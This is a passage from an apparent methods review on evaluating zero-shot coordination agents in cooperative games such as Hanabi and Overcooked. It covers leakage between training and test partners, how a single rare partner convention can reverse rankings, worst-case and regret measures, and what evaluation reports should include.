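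Tests with people don't depend on a realistic model of human play, but the results can depend on which people take part. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired a range of Hanabi players with two agents and with human experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours. Both agents scored higher than the experts overall. The agents tended to do better than the experts when paired with non-experts, but the experts had a clear lead when paired with other experts. These differences are uncertain because the groups were small, but a trial with beginners could easily rank the same agents differently from a trial with experts.

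### When training and test partners come from the same procedure

A test partner can be new to an agent but still behave much like its training partners. Suppose a procedure produces convention i with probability pᵢ, real partners follow it with probability qᵢ, and an agent earns sᵢ with a partner who follows it. If the test partners come from the same procedure as the training partners, the test estimates Σ pᵢsᵢ, but the agent's real performance is Σ qᵢsᵢ. A convention the procedure never produces, such as tomato soup in Yu and colleagues' kitchen, is missing from both the training and test partners, however many new seeds the tester adds.

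In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) trained Overcooked agents with 16 partners and tested them with a second population, made by the same procedure, that shared no policies with the first. Ni and colleagues likewise made both their training and test partners by adding random rewards to the game.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested with a model of human play and 24 real people as partners. Their new method beat HiPT, an earlier method, in all five kitchens with all three kinds of partner, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the shared procedure. The comparison between the older methods is less certain. In Coordination Ring, HiPT led Fictitious Co-Play by 12 points with partners from the shared procedure but trailed by 2 with the human model.

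Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) measured the effect more directly in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*. In their game, two players land a spacecraft, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They trained agents with four kinds of partner, including a new kind with human-like reaction delays and limited perception. They then tested ten agents from each training group with 15 new partners of each kind.

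| Training partners | New partners of the same kind | Partners of the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| Jointly trained population | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| One partner that learns alongside the agent | 242.7 | 222.7 |
| Partners with human-like limits | 203.4 | 266.6 |

Fictitious Co-Play would have scored 77 points higher than the agents trained with human-like limits if each had played only with the kind of partner it trained with. With the two kinds of partner that neither had trained with, the agents trained with human-like limits scored 4 points higher, which is within the margin of error.

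The drops in the table overstate the leak, because every agent did worst with partners that had human-like limits. Based on Simmons and colleagues' other results, the drop without those partners would be about 22 points instead of 48 for Fictitious Co-Play, and about 10 instead of 35 for the jointly trained population. They plan a trial with 100 people to check whether rankings from artificial partners hold for human ones.

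### How one rare convention can reverse a ranking

In the matching game, the result of an evaluation can depend heavily on a single test partner. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds, each match earns a point, and each partner makes the same choice every round, either A, B or C. Agent X tries A first and switches to B after a mismatch, but never tries C. Agent Y tries C first, then A, then B. Each agent keeps the first choice that matches.

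| Partner | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 9 |
| Always B | 9 | 8 |
| Always C | 0 | 10 |

In a test with four A partners and four B partners, X averages 9.5 and Y averages 8.5. Adding one C partner lowers X's average to 8.44 (76/9) and raises Y's to 8.67 (78/9), so Y now ranks above X even though neither agent has changed.

Which ranking is right depends on how many real partners follow C. If a share q of them do and the rest split evenly between A and B, X averages 9.5(1 − q) and Y averages 8.5(1 − q) + 10q, so Y is better only if q is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Y scores higher on the larger test set, which gives C a weight of 11 per cent, but Y would be the wrong choice if only 5 per cent of real partners followed C. X scores higher on the smaller set, but would be the wrong choice if 20 per cent did. Evaluators can reweight the results for each convention when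 they learn more about real partners, but only if the test included that convention.

The choice of average can also change the ranking. ZSC-Eval summarises results with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores to reduce the influence of extreme values. In the test with nine partners, dropping the two lowest and two highest scores leaves X with a mean of 9.4 and Y with 8.6. X is ahead again because its complete failure with C is among the dropped scores.

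*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses two measures that would reveal this failure. One is the agent's score with its worst partner, which is 0 for X and 8 for Y. The other is the agent's largest regret, where regret is the best possible score with a partner minus the agent's score with that partner. The best possible score here is 10 with every partner, so the largest regret is 10 for X and 2 for Y. Regret is more useful when the test includes a partner that no agent can score with, because that partner would reduce every agent's worst score to zero but add no regret.

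### What to report

A report on cooperation should state the number of training seeds for the tested agents and for their partners, separately from the number of games. Dizdarević and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play over 1,000 games but trained only one final agent, because its population needed 36 seeds and 144 checkpoints.

Researchers should also report how they selected runs and partners. If they discard weak runs, as Wolski and colleagues did, their results apply only to competent agents. Choosing the best of several seeds overstates how well a method typically performs. Tuning a method's settings on the test partners is another form of leakage, even if the agent never trains with them. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this research, avoids this by tuning them on a third group of partners, separate from the training and test partners.

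A full matrix of scores, with a row for each agent and a column for each test partner, lets readers find a failure with one convention or recalculate the average with different weights. It should list the seats separately if the players' jobs or views differ. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests each agent with 12 partners in both starting positions, for five games each. Alongside the average, the report should name the worst partner and give the score a good teammate earns with that partner. *CooT* reports this best-response score for each test partner. Medians can also add information. In Dizdarević and colleagues' two-player test, Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play had nearly equal means, 13.91 and 14.01, but medians of 19 and 16. Other-Play was usually the better partner but probably failed completely more often.

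Error bars should cover differences between training runs. The error bars in Ni and colleagues' main results cover only the random events of the test games. Lucas and Allen's standard errors are at most 0.02 points because they played so many games, but their off-belief results come from only five trained agents. Simmons and colleagues randomly sampled both their trained agents and their test partners 5,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the results each time. The range covering the middle 95 per cent of those results reflects the choice of both seeds and partners, but it can't account for kinds of partner missing from the test set.
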